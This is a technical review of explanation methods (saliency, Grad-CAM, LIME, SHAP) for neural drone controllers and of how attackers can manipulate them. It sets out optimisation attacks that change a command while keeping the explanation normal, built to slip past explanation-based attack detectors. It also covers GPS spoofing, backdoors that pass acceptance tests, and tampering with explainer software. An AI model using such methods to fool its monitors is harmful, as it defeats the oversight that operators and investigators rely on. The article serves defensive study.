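# Robustness and security of explanations for autonomous drone controllers

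## How a drone controller is explained, and three ways the explanation can fail

An autonomous drone flies without a pilot, using onboard software to read its sensors and issue flight commands. In much current research, that software is a neural network that learned to fly in a simulator. Such a network can steer a drone around trees it has never encountered, but an engineer who reads the network's many learned numbers finds out almost nothing about why the drone turned left.

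Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have built tools to answer that question. Drone researchers have adopted one family of these tools, which computes attributions. An attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to one output of a model. For a drone, the output is a flight command, and the inputs are the pixels of a camera image and a few numbers describing where the goal is. The program that computes the scores is called the explainer.

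The scores are calculated, so anyone who can influence the calculation can influence the scores. This makes explanations a security matter, because a false one can reassure an operator whose drone is under attack or send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. Most experiments on the subject use image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures, and most of the drone experiments take place in simulators. How far each result applies to a real aircraft in flight therefore has to be judged separately.

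### The controller

Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, a network receives a description of the drone's situation (the state), issues a command and receives a numerical reward, which is positive for progress towards the goal and negative for a crash. Over many thousands of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The resulting rule for choosing a command in each state is the policy, or controller.

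Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) observe in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* that recent designs have converged on one structure. A stereo camera or laser scanner supplies a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and respond to patterns such as edges, reduce it to a short list of features. The autopilot estimates the drone's position, and the software uses that estimate to calculate the distance and bearing to the goal. A later layer joins these values to the image features, and the layers after it turn the combined list into a forward speed and a yaw rate, which is how fast the drone rotates left or right.

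The goal information is joined to the image data late in the network because an image has thousands of values and the goal information only two or three. A network that took them in together might learn to give the goal too little weight. The goal information has to include distance as well as bearing, because bearing alone does not distinguish a goal in front of an obstacle from one behind it.

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one of the simplest versions in simulation. It takes in five successive depth images, the distance and the bearing, and outputs a forward speed and a yaw rate of up to 45 degrees per second in either direction. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, flew a more complex version outdoors.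 Their network compresses a depth image of 192 by 108 pixels into 128 numbers and combines them with information from seven other readings: the offset to the goal along three axes, three rotation rates and the heading error. A memory layer lets the network use earlier views, and the output includes a vertical speed. They trained the image-compressing part on an existing collection of depth images of places such as streets, buildings and trails, and the steering part in simulation. The finished controller covered 650 metres of field trials on a commercial drone more than ten times as heavy as the simulated one, so the architecture that researchers explain and attack in simulators can also fly a real drone.

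Explanations of such controllers go back at least to *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning* (He, Aouf and Song, 2021), now chiefly of historical interest. He, Aouf and Song trained a controller in simulation, put it on a self-assembled quadrotor and sent it towards a goal 35 metres away behind a large tree. Four of five flights succeeded. Ten seconds into one flight, the controller commanded a left turn of 23.3 degrees per second. The explainer attributed the turn mainly to image features, and the heat map highlighted the edge of the tree. A second later, the turn had slowed to 10.2 degrees per second, which the explainer again attributed mainly to image features. At twelve seconds, the tree was out of the camera's view and the drone turned right. The angle between its heading and the goal then received the largest score.

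The explanation is short and, at each moment, agrees with what a bystander could see, which is roughly what everybody hopes for. But three moments and one tree are thin evidence, and He and colleagues themselves called feature attribution "pretty shallow".

### Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and LIME

He et al. define an attribution for a model F, an input x with components x₁ to xₙ, and a second input x′, the baseline, which represents a situation where nothing in particular is happening. The attribution is a list of numbers a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to the baseline. In the terms used in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), this is a local explanation, because it concerns one command in one situation and not the controller's behaviour as a whole. It is also post-hoc, because the explainer is applied after training and does not change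 the controller.

The simplest explainer computes a derivative for each input, which measures how fast the command would change if that input alone changed a little. For an image, the derivatives of all the pixels form a saliency map. The method also works on numerical inputs that aren't images. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) applies it to a simulated aircraft that must keep out of a no-fly zone. When the aircraft is near the zone, the zone's coordinates dominate the scores.

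A well-known defect of gradients is that they can be zero even for an input that caused the output to change. A small example from He and colleagues uses ReLU, a function common in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, and only x could have caused the change. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit. Similarly, when a controller's yaw command has already reached its limit, the obstacle that drove it there can have a gradient of zero.

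Grad-CAM uses the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, each a coarse picture of where one pattern occurs in the image. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to each map, averages it over the map to obtain a weight, and adds up the weighted maps. The sum, stretched to the size of the image, is a heat map. *CMRL* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to the depth images of its new drone navigation controller and finds that this controller responds more strongly to small and distant obstacles than an older one, MAVRL, whose heat maps are more diffuse. The comparison is by eye, on chosen scenes. Because the goal's distance and bearing do not pass through the convolutional layers, Grad-CAM never gives them a score. The heat map for a drone turning away from a tree therefore looks much the same whether the tree or the goal caused the turn.

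Both methods need full access to the network, whereas LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) only needs to query it. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by blanking out patches of the image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights are the attributions. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, puts LIME's default at about 2,000 queries. The controller of He and colleagues could run 60 times a second on its small onboard computer, so explaining a single command with LIME would take over half a minute if the queries ran one after another. LIME is therefore more suitable for an auditor without access to the model's internals than for use on a drone in flight.

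### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed unequally. The players here are the inputs, and the winnings are the command. Write N for the set of n inputs and v(S) for the command when only the inputs in the subset S have their actual values and the rest sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of input i is

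φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

with the sum running over every subset S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in the command when input i joins the subset. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The value is thus an input's average contribution over all the orders in which one can add the inputs. A useful property follows: the values always add up to the command minus the command at the baseline, with nothing left over.

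A toy controller shows the formula at work. Let b be the bearing to the goal in degrees, negative when the goal lies to the left. Let p be the proximity of the nearest obstacle, from 0 for none in view to 1 for contact. The yaw rate, in degrees per second and positive to the right, is

yaw = 0.6·b·(1 − p) + 30·p

The drone turns towards its goal in open air. As an obstacle comes nearer, the goal affects the command less and the drone swerves right. If the goal is 20 degrees to the left and an obstacle is close, with b = −20 and p = 0.8, the command is −2.4 + 24 = 21.6 degrees per second to the right. At the baseline, (0, 0), the goal is straight ahead, there is no obstacle in the way, and the command is 0.

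The two inputs can be added in two orders. If the bearing comes first, it moves the command from 0 to −12, and the obstacle then raises it to 21.6, a contribution of 33.6. If the obstacle comes first, it contributes 24, and the bearing then subtracts 2.4. The average contribution is (−12 − 2.4)/2 = −7.2 for the bearing and (33.6 + 24)/2 = 28.8 for the obstacle. These sum to 21.6, the whole command. An operator can read this as "the obstacle pushed hard right, the goal pulled weakly left". The gradients at the same point are 0.12 for the bearing and 42 for the obstacle, but these are sensitivities in different units and cannot be meaningfully added.

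The explanation also depends on the baseline, which usually gets too little scrutiny. If the controller and sensor readings stay the same but the baseline is a typical moment in a cluttered wood (b = 0 and p = 0.5, where the command is 15), the obstacle's value drops from 28.8 to 10.8 and the bearing's shrinks from −7.2 to −4.2. The original values explain why the drone is turning compared with flight in open air, and the new ones explain why compared with flight among trees. Both are correct, but an operator who does not know the baseline cannot tell which explanation is on the screen.

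Researchers therefore choose different background situations. He et al. chose a depth image without obstacles and a stationary drone 70 metres from its goal. Meer, Hörmann et al. (2025) drew a sample from their simulator in *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management*, which explains when a drone should switch between mobile phone masts, not how it should fly.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images, because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets and even a small depth image has thousands of pixels. DeepSHAP approximates them with one backward pass. It runs the network on the actual input and on the baseline, and records how much each unit's values differ between the two runs. For a ReLU unit, it divides the difference in the unit's output by the difference in its input. It then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives, and multiplies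 each input's total ratio by that input's difference from the baseline. In the flat example above, the output differs by 1 and the input by 2, so the ratio is ½ and x receives ½ × 2 = 1, which is the full credit it did not get from the gradient. The result is exact for a purely linear network and approximate otherwise.

The computing time still depends on what is scored. He and colleagues scored a short list of image features and could do it during flight. Hickling and colleagues scored all 163,840 pixels of their five depth images, which took more than 13 seconds per time step.

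On a run through their simulated course, Hickling and colleagues also found that inputs to a real network opposed each other as they did in the toy controller. While an obstacle kept the drone off its line, the bearing's value grew in the direction of the goal, and the depth image's value stayed high in the opposite direction. The sum of the values tracked the yaw command closely, apart from a small constant gap, which they read as a built-in tendency to turn slightly left. The additive property explains the gap more simply, as the command at the baseline.

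### Three failures

Suppose an attacker wants the explanation to mislead. Let x be the unaltered sensor reading and x̃ the reading that reaches the controller. The explanation can fail in three ways, which need different defences.

The explanation can change while the action stays the same. The controller gives practically the same command for x̃ as for x, but the attributions differ, so a turn caused by a tree now seems to come from a patch of empty sky. In the toy controller, the readings b = 0 and p = 0.72 also yield 21.6 degrees per second, but with attributions of 0 and 21.6 instead of −7.2 and 28.8. These readings are visibly different from the original ones, and both explanations are correct. In a deep network, the explanation can vary far more for the same command, because the network's slopes can change sharply while its output stays nearly constant, and a perturbation too small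 for a person to notice may be enough. The drone still flies safely, but the changed explanation harms whoever relies on it.

The action can change while the explanation looks normal. This is the more dangerous case, since the drone goes where the attacker wants and the display gives no hint of it. An attacker can learn what a normal explanation looks like from published research. Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*, trained four simulated drones independently and found in all of them that the highest SHAP values lay on the edges of nearby obstacles, much as in the real flight around the tree. An attacker who keeps the scores on those edges will satisfy most viewers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates an attack that forces a wrong label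 while the explanation stays close to the one for the right label. The attack was tested on classifiers of recorded signals such as heart traces. This result refutes the idea that a stable explanation implies a sound decision, but it does not establish how hard the attack is against a controller that issues a new command ten times a second.

Both definitions are harder to apply to flight commands. A yaw rate nearly always changes a little, unlike a classifier's label, so "the same action" needs a tolerance. Hickling and colleagues counted an attack on the controller as successful only if it changed the yaw rate by at least 30 degrees per second. They would have reported more successes with a lower threshold, and any claim that an attack left the action unchanged depends on a similar choice.

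Finally, the explanation can describe the model correctly while the sensor data are false. Jung and colleagues explain why this is easy to cause in the common design. The distance and the bearing to the goal both come from the drone's estimate of its own position, so counterfeit satellite navigation signals that shift the estimate change both inputs. Suppose the shift changes the toy controller's bearing from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right. The command becomes 26.4, and the explanation correctly attributes 7.2 to the bearing and 19.2 to the obstacle, but the goal is still on the left. No improvement to the explainer can fix this, because the error is in the sensor data.

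An attribution may also misdescribe the model with no attacker anywhere near, which is a matter of faithfulness and a separate doubt.

### Who might attack, and what they can reach

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explainers, sorts attackers by whether they can manipulate the input, the model or the whole explanation system. Noppel later gives training data a separate category. For a drone, it helps to divide the input category too, because someone with a radio transmitter in a field has very different capabilities from someone inside the ground network.

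| What the attacker reaches | What the attacker can do there |
|---|---|
| Surroundings and radio signals | Place objects in the camera's view, or broadcast counterfeit navigation signals, without touching the drone |
| Data link | Alter readings, logs or explanations on their way between drone and ground |
| Training data | Add examples before training, so that the finished controller contains a backdoor |
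| Model file | Change the controller's parameters directly, before installation or during an update |
| Explanation software | Swap the baseline, the explainer or its output, and leave the controller alone |

The attacks in the table differ in difficulty as well as in reach. Jung and colleagues doubt that attacks on depth images are practical outdoors, because they require precise changes to a great many pixels, and consider false position signals much easier to use. Hickling and colleagues gave their simulated attacker complete knowledge of the network and direct access to its input image. In the field, an attacker would have to compromise the drone to get that access. When the controller runs on board, as it did on the drones used by He and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, the depth images never travel over the data link, which limits what an attacker on the link can do. An explanation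 sent to the ground does travel over the link, and the coordinates of the goal may too.

An attacker who tampers with the model has to get it past acceptance tests. Noppel and Wressnegger express this as a constraint that the manipulated model's accuracy on test data be at most a small amount ε below the original's. For a drone, the natural counterpart to accuracy is the share of test courses completed, which a backdoor need not lower as long as the trigger doesn't appear during the tests. An attacker who tampers with the explanation software doesn't face this constraint, because the drone flies exactly as before.

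### Who relies on explanations, and when

The developer is the first to use explanations, before release. Noppel recounts the standard example of success, an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses until attributions showed that it was relying on a photographer's watermark. A drone developer would look for a similar fault, such as a controller that steers by shadows on the ground. An attack through poisoned training data or a backdoor with a disguised explanation would come at this stage, when faults are still easy to correct.

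A certifier judges a finished controller, mostly on evidence that someone else prepared. That evidence could include attributions, but their value depends on whether the certifier can recompute them with a known explainer and a declared baseline or has to accept the pictures as supplied.

If the remote operator sees explanations at all, it is during the flight. He and colleagues turned their explanations into short phrases, such as an instruction to slow down and turn right, together with the two inputs that contributed most. But their controller issued ten commands a second, too many for an operator to read a phrase about each, so a display has to select or summarise the explanations. Meer and colleagues pass SHAP values to a language model, which writes a sentence for the network's operators, and they list invented content and security weaknesses among the risks. The language model makes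 the explanation easier to read, but it is also one more program that an attacker could tamper with.

An automatic monitor can keep up with the controller's decisions, which a person cannot do. It compares each new set of attributions with the usual pattern and raises an alarm when they differ. Hickling and colleagues built a SHAP-based attack detector of this kind for their simulated drone. An attack that preserves the explanation is designed to evade such a monitor.

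The accident investigator has the most time, and can recompute every attribution from the recorded sensor readings and a trusted copy of the controller. This protects against a corrupted explainer or an altered display, but not against counterfeit navigation signals. If the log contains only the drone's estimated position, the new attributions will be as correct and as misleading as the old ones. The investigator would need an outside record, such as a radar track, to learn where the drone really was.

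## Small input changes that rewrite an explanation or keep it looking normal

Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny, well-chosen change to an image can make a network mislabel it. Explanations are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. An attacker who can alter the images, but not the controller or the explainer, can try to change only the explanation, or to change the controller's command while the explanation still looks normal. Most experiments on these attacks assume that the attacker knows every parameter of the network.

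### Changing the explanation and keeping the output

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, stated the task of changing only the explanation as an optimisation problem. Let a(x) be the attributions for an image x, and let δ be the perturbation. The attacker tries to

maximise D( a(x), a(x + δ) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and the same label for x + δ as for x.

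D measures how much two explanations differ. For example, it can be the number of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that drop out of the top 1,000, or the distance that the centre of the saliency map moves.

In each round, their attack calculates how D would respond if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves every pixel half a brightness level in the direction that increases D. If a pixel ends up more than ε from its original value, the attack moves it back to that limit. After 300 rounds, it keeps the image whose explanation changed the most, considering only images that still have the original label.

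ReLU networks cause a difficulty here. A gradient explanation is already a derivative, so the attack needs a derivative of a derivative, and for a function made of flat pieces that is zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran the attack on a copy of the network in which a smooth curve called softplus replaces each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU. The images found on the smooth copy also changed the original network's explanations.

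They tried this on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with a small classifier and three explainers: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT is the backward pass of ratios that DeepSHAP uses. The attacks disturbed the explanations far more than random noise of the same size did, while the labels stayed the same and the classifier's confidence hardly changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, which the classifier still labelled correctly, the attack moved the focus of the saliency map to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

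Low pixel overlap does not necessarily mean that an explanation would mislead a viewer. With ε = 8, random noise alone left less than 30 per cent overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after, yet the overall shape of the maps barely changed. The movement of the map's centre agreed best with what a viewer notices, and by that measure too, the attacks changed the maps much more than noise did.

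Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the false explanation in advance. If a* is the explanation the attacker wants, their attack searches for an altered image x̃ that minimises

‖a(x̃) − a*‖² + γ · ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖²

The left-hand term moves the explanation towards the target, the right-hand term keeps the output from changing, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another, the saliency map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

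Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explainers, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, using the VGG-16 classifier. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. The manipulated explanation maps closely resembled the target maps. The attack gave comparable results on three other classifiers.

These classifiers are too old to judge current image recognition by, but many drone controllers still use similar small convolutional networks. The weakness comes from how such networks calculate.

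### Why a gradient can jump while the output stands still

A small input perturbation δ changes a gradient explanation by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the inputs. The attack can therefore work only if the network's gradient varies with the input. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, H is zero and no perturbation can change the explanation.

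Attacks on explanations are also easier when the model has many inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a single unit, g(w·x), where w is a list of weights and g is a smooth curve. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes each gradient score by a proportion that grows with ε·Σ|wᵢ|. If w has length 1 and n equal entries, Σ|wᵢ| is √n, which is about 1.7 for three numerical readings and about 405 for the 163,840 pixels that Hickling and colleagues scored for each command. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the larger ImageNet ones.

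In this one-unit model, though, all the scores grow or shrink together, so their relative sizes never change. A network needs at least two competing units to move credit from one input to another.

A simple example is a controller whose braking command equals the larger of two warning signals, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ comes from the left half of the depth image and x₂ from the right. With signals of 1.00 and 0.99, the command is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the braking to the left signal alone. With signals of 0.99 and 1.00, the command is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each signal has changed by only 0.01 and the drone brakes just as hard, but the explanation has switched from an obstacle on the left to one on the right.

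Dombrowski and colleagues generalised this picture with geometry. All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1, the surface is an L-shaped line with its corner at (1, 1), and the gradient turns through a right angle at the corner. If n(p) is the gradient at a point p, scaled to length 1, then for a smooth network

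‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

where λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface nearby and d is the distance from p to q along the surface. The distance along the surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance, which gives the attacker extra room. In the example, it is 0.02 against 0.014.

The surfaces of a ReLU network are flat pieces joined at sharp edges. The curvature at an edge is infinite, so the formula sets no limit on how much the gradient can change. A softplus network has rounded edges, so the limit is finite and proportional to β. Defences based on smoothing start from this result.

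Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both saliency maps are correct, because each shows the true slope of the network at its own input. The attack exploits the network's shape, so an audit of the explainer would find no error. But an operator who asks why the drone is braking wants to know which obstacle matters, and the slope at one exact point is a poor answer when two obstacles matter almost equally.

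### How much depends on the explainer and the baseline

Shapley values give a steadier explanation of the same controller. With a baseline of (0, 0) and signals of 1.00 and 0.99, the left signal contributes 1.00 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, an average of 0.505. The right signal contributes 0.99 if added first and 0 if added second, an average of 0.495. When the signals change to 0.99 and 1.00, the two averages swap. An operator would correctly read both explanations as "two obstacles, about equally important".

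DeepSHAP does not behave this well. A ReLU network can compute the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). In the first situation, the ReLU unit's input and output both differ from the baseline by 0.01, so their ratio is 1 and the left signal gets all the credit. In the second, the unit's output is zero, so the ratio is 0 and the right signal gets all the credit. Integrated gradients flips in the same way, because the larger signal stays larger along the whole line from (0, 0).

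| Explainer and baseline | Signals (1.00, 0.99) | Signals (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, no baseline | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, baseline (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, baseline (0.2, 0) | (0.80, 0) | (0.75, 0.05) |
| Exact Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The baseline of (0.2, 0) removes the jump because the two signals are no longer tied at the starting point. The steadier scores still give nearly all the credit to the left signal, even when the right one is larger, so a stable explanation isn't necessarily useful. Ties are a realistic concern for drones because the baseline He and colleagues chose, a depth image without obstacles, may contain large areas of equal values.

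Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) supports the general lesson that fragility depends on the explainer, but some of its details are wrong. They compare more than twenty explainers, partly on whether the attributions are continuous, meaning that they cannot jump when the input changes very slightly. They mark the plain gradient as only conditionally continuous, because of ReLU's sharp corner, and exact Shapley values as continuous whenever the function v(S) is, which holds for a controller built from standard layers. Both entries agree with the example. But they also mark integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as unconditionally continuous, and the flip from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00) shows that this is wrong for a ReLU network whose baseline lies on a tie. They also list Grad-CAM among the explainers that Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated,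 though neither group tested it.

Small input changes can also shift exact Shapley values substantially, even when the model is continuous. The values barely moved in the example because changing a signal by 0.01 changes the maximum by at most 0.01. A deep network is also continuous, but a small change in its input can change its output sharply. A Shapley value averages over the network's commands for partly blanked images, and those can still change when an attacker holds the command for the full image steady.

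Exact values can be computed only for a few inputs, but treating the whole depth image as one input, alongside the distance and bearing to the goal, leaves only 2³ = 8 subsets. The controller of He and colleagues could evaluate them in about 0.13 seconds. Such an explanation can show whether the image or the goal caused a turn, but not which obstacle did. It also gives an attacker fewer scores to rearrange.

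### Changing the output and keeping the explanation

An attack aimed only at the output often disturbs the explanation too, because the attacker does not try to preserve it. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, but in *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested controllers. They attacked four agents from the Dreamer family in 20 simulated tasks, such as moving objects with a robot arm, balancing a pole and walking. A Dreamer agent compresses each camera image into an internal state, learns to predict how that state will change, and uses the predictions to learn which actions lead to reward. Its actions are continuous, like a drone's yaw rate, but none of the tasks involves a drone.

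Zhang, Tan and colleagues perturbed the camera images with five attacks, each targeting a different part of the agent, such as its choice of action or its estimate of future reward. On the balancing and movement tasks, the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 82 per cent of the maximum under random noise, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes. Under the five attacks, it scored between 35 and 42 per cent.

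To see how the explanations changed, the researchers took the twentieth frame of a task in which a jointed arm must reach a target. They made a saliency map by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the agent's action changed. The share of the map lying on the target fell in all four agents, by 24 to 40 per cent of its original value. The map's centre moved away from the target in two agents, by 1.9 and 2.9 pixels in an image 64 pixels wide, and about one pixel closer in the other two. A measure of how widely the scores were spread hardly changed.

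This is weak evidence that attacks on controllers leave visible marks. Even without an attack, only 3 to 4 per cent of each map lay on the target. The experiment covers a single frame of a single task, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues themselves treat it as complementary evidence. They also report no saliency results for random noise. Given what Ghorbani and colleagues found about noise, we cannot tell how much of the shift came from the attack's success and how much would have come from any disturbance of that size.

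In any case, these attackers were not trying to hide. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that does try. It changes the label and controls the saliency map at the same time, by minimising

L(F(x̃), c) + λ · ‖a(x̃) − a*‖²

while no pixel moves by more than ε. L is small when the classifier gives high probability to c, the wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The target explanation a* can be the saliency map of the unaltered image, so that the viewer sees nothing unusual. The search works better with a head start, so the attack first runs some 400 steps against the label alone and then pursues both goals together.

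Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers and four explainers: the plain gradient, CAM, MASK and RTS. CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM that also combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. MASK searches for the smallest region whose removal spoils the prediction. RTS is a second neural network trained to produce saliency maps directly. The table gives the results for the classifier ResNet-50. The distances are the average per-pixel difference from the original map, on a scale from 0 to 1.

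| Explainer | Joint attack forces the chosen label | Map distance, ordinary attack | Map distance, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The success rates measure only the label, so the distances are needed to judge whether the explanation still looked normal. The attack preserved explanations best for RTS, where the highlighted regions before and after the attack overlapped by more than 90 per cent. For every explainer, the overlap exceeded 50 per cent, the usual threshold for a match in object detection. It was lowest for the gradient. The attack also worked on a prize-winning skin-lesion classifier, which suggests that specialised training offers no protection.

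The gradient is relatively resistant, plausibly because the attacker exploits it to change the label, and it is hard to exploit the gradient heavily without altering it. Even so, the attack produced the wrong label every time.

### Why one image can satisfy both demands

A small input change can completely alter a classifier's output while leaving the explanation the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the explainer and the classifier are only partly linked. Each explainer captures one aspect of the classifier's calculation. The gradient describes the output's slope at one input, CAM describes the last convolutional layer, and MASK describes how the output changes when parts of the image are removed. An attacker therefore needs to preserve only the aspect that the chosen explainer captures.

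They tested the idea by choosing a random wrong label and a random rectangle or circle as the target explanation. If labels and explanations were tightly linked, few images could produce both. The attack produced the wrong label in at least 99 per cent of cases, and for three of the explainers the maps were far closer to the random shape than to the original map. For CAM, the distance was 0.04 to the random shape and 0.50 to the original map. For the gradient, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so its link to the label is tighter than the general conclusion suggests.

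The result is less surprising given the numbers involved. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values that the attacker can adjust. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions, so a CAM map is 49 numbers stretched to the size of the photograph. The attacker has to control those 49 numbers and a label, with thousands of adjustable values for each. Grad-CAM maps are just as coarse, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues state that the attack extends to them.

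A disguise made for one explainer mostly fails against another, as it should if each captures a different aspect of the model's behavior. Images disguised against the gradient had a CAM distance of 0.24, no better than the 0.22 of an ordinary attack. Images disguised against MASK had an RTS distance of 0.74, which is far from normal. Disguises made for CAM were the exception and partly carried over, lowering the distance from 0.28 to 0.18 for MASK and from 0.22 to 0.13 for RTS. A second explainer is therefore a useful check against an attacker who does not expect it, but one who does can add it to the attack's objective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised this possibility, which matters for any alarm built on explanations, but did not test it.

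When attributions sum to the change in the output, as they do for integrated gradients, an attack cannot change the output without also changing the attributions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove this by using the original image as the baseline for the altered one, so that the attributions' absolute values must sum to at least the size of the change in the output. This constrains the total but barely limits how the explanation looks. In an image of 50,176 pixels, a change in probability from 0 to 1 may amount to only 0.00002 per pixel, which no viewer will see.

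### From classifiers to flying controllers

None of these experiments attacked the explanation of a drone controller. Ghorbani and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues all attacked explanations of classifiers. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attacked controllers, but they only measured how the explanations changed and didn't try to control the change. How far the findings apply to drones therefore depends on whether the mechanism still works given four differences between a labelled photograph and a flight.

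**Continuous commands.** The objectives need little rewriting. To keep the flight unchanged, the attacker replaces the equal-label condition with |F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ τ, where τ is the largest change in yaw rate that counts as no change. Even a small τ could matter if the error was in the same direction at every step, since one degree per second adds up to ten degrees in ten seconds. A controller that steers towards a goal limits this buildup. The toy controller from the previous section turns at 0.6 times the bearing in open air, so a steady error of one degree per second would turn it no more than about 1.7 degrees off course.

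An attacker who wants to steer the drone while keeping its explanation normal targets a false yaw rate instead of a false label. Because Shapley values are additive, an attack that changes the yaw rate by 30 degrees per second, the threshold Hickling and colleagues used, must change the sum of the values by exactly 30. Spread evenly over 163,840 pixels, that is less than 0.0002 per pixel, which is invisible on a saliency map. If the explainer instead reports one total each for the image, distance and bearing, the change must appear in at least one of them. It still may not look suspicious, because a nearby tree can legitimately produce the same total.

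When a controller uses several sensors, an attacker who controls only the image cannot change the bearing, though the image can affect how much credit the bearing receives. In the toy controller, with the bearing fixed at −20, the proximity p determines both the command and the two Shapley values. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the command from 21.6 to 25.8 and the Shapley values from −7.2 and 28.8 to −6.6 and 32.4. No choice of p gives a false command with the old explanation. A real controller receives thousands of pixels instead of one number, and those extra inputs make the attack possible. The numerical readings give the attacker much less freedom than the pixels do. An attacker who faces only Grad-CAM does not need to preserve any scores for those readings, because Grad-CAM never scores them.

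The controller of Hickling and colleagues keeps each camera frame in its input for five steps, whereas an image classifier processes each image separately. An attacker who alters frames as they leave the camera must therefore find a perturbation that works in all five positions. Altering the finished input is easier because the attacker can adjust all five images afresh at each step, but it requires deeper access to the system.

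An attacker would also have little time to compute each perturbation during flight. The joint attack ran for up to 1,000 steps per photograph. On the onboard computer that He and colleagues used, 1,000 forward passes would take about 17 seconds, while their controller issued a command every tenth of a second. A faster computer would help, and starting from the previous frame's perturbation might too, since successive frames look alike. The attacks in *ARB4WM* needed only ten steps per frame, but they did not have to keep an explanation looking normal.

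Those attacks were also less effective when they hit fewer frames. R2-Dreamer's average robustness score across four tasks was 0.58 when every frame was attacked, 0.77 with every second frame and 0.94 with every fourth. Perturbing the first half of a run did more damage than perturbing the second half, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute to errors that persist in the agent's memory. Dutta and colleagues' outdoor controller also has a memory layer. If a perturbation left traces there, the drone could turn wrongly after the camera image had returned to normal, and an explainer that scores only the current inputs would attribute the turn to harmless parts of that image.

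In all four studies, the attackers edited the pixel values of a digital image directly. Outdoors, they would have to make the camera record the same pattern from changing distances and angles. This is harder with a depth image, because a pattern printed on a wall changes the wall's colour but not its distance. To alter the depth values, the pattern would have to disrupt the stereo matching that calculates them, with a precision of a few brightness levels across thousands of pixels. Jung and colleagues already doubt that plain attacks are practical, and a disguised attack requires even more precision.

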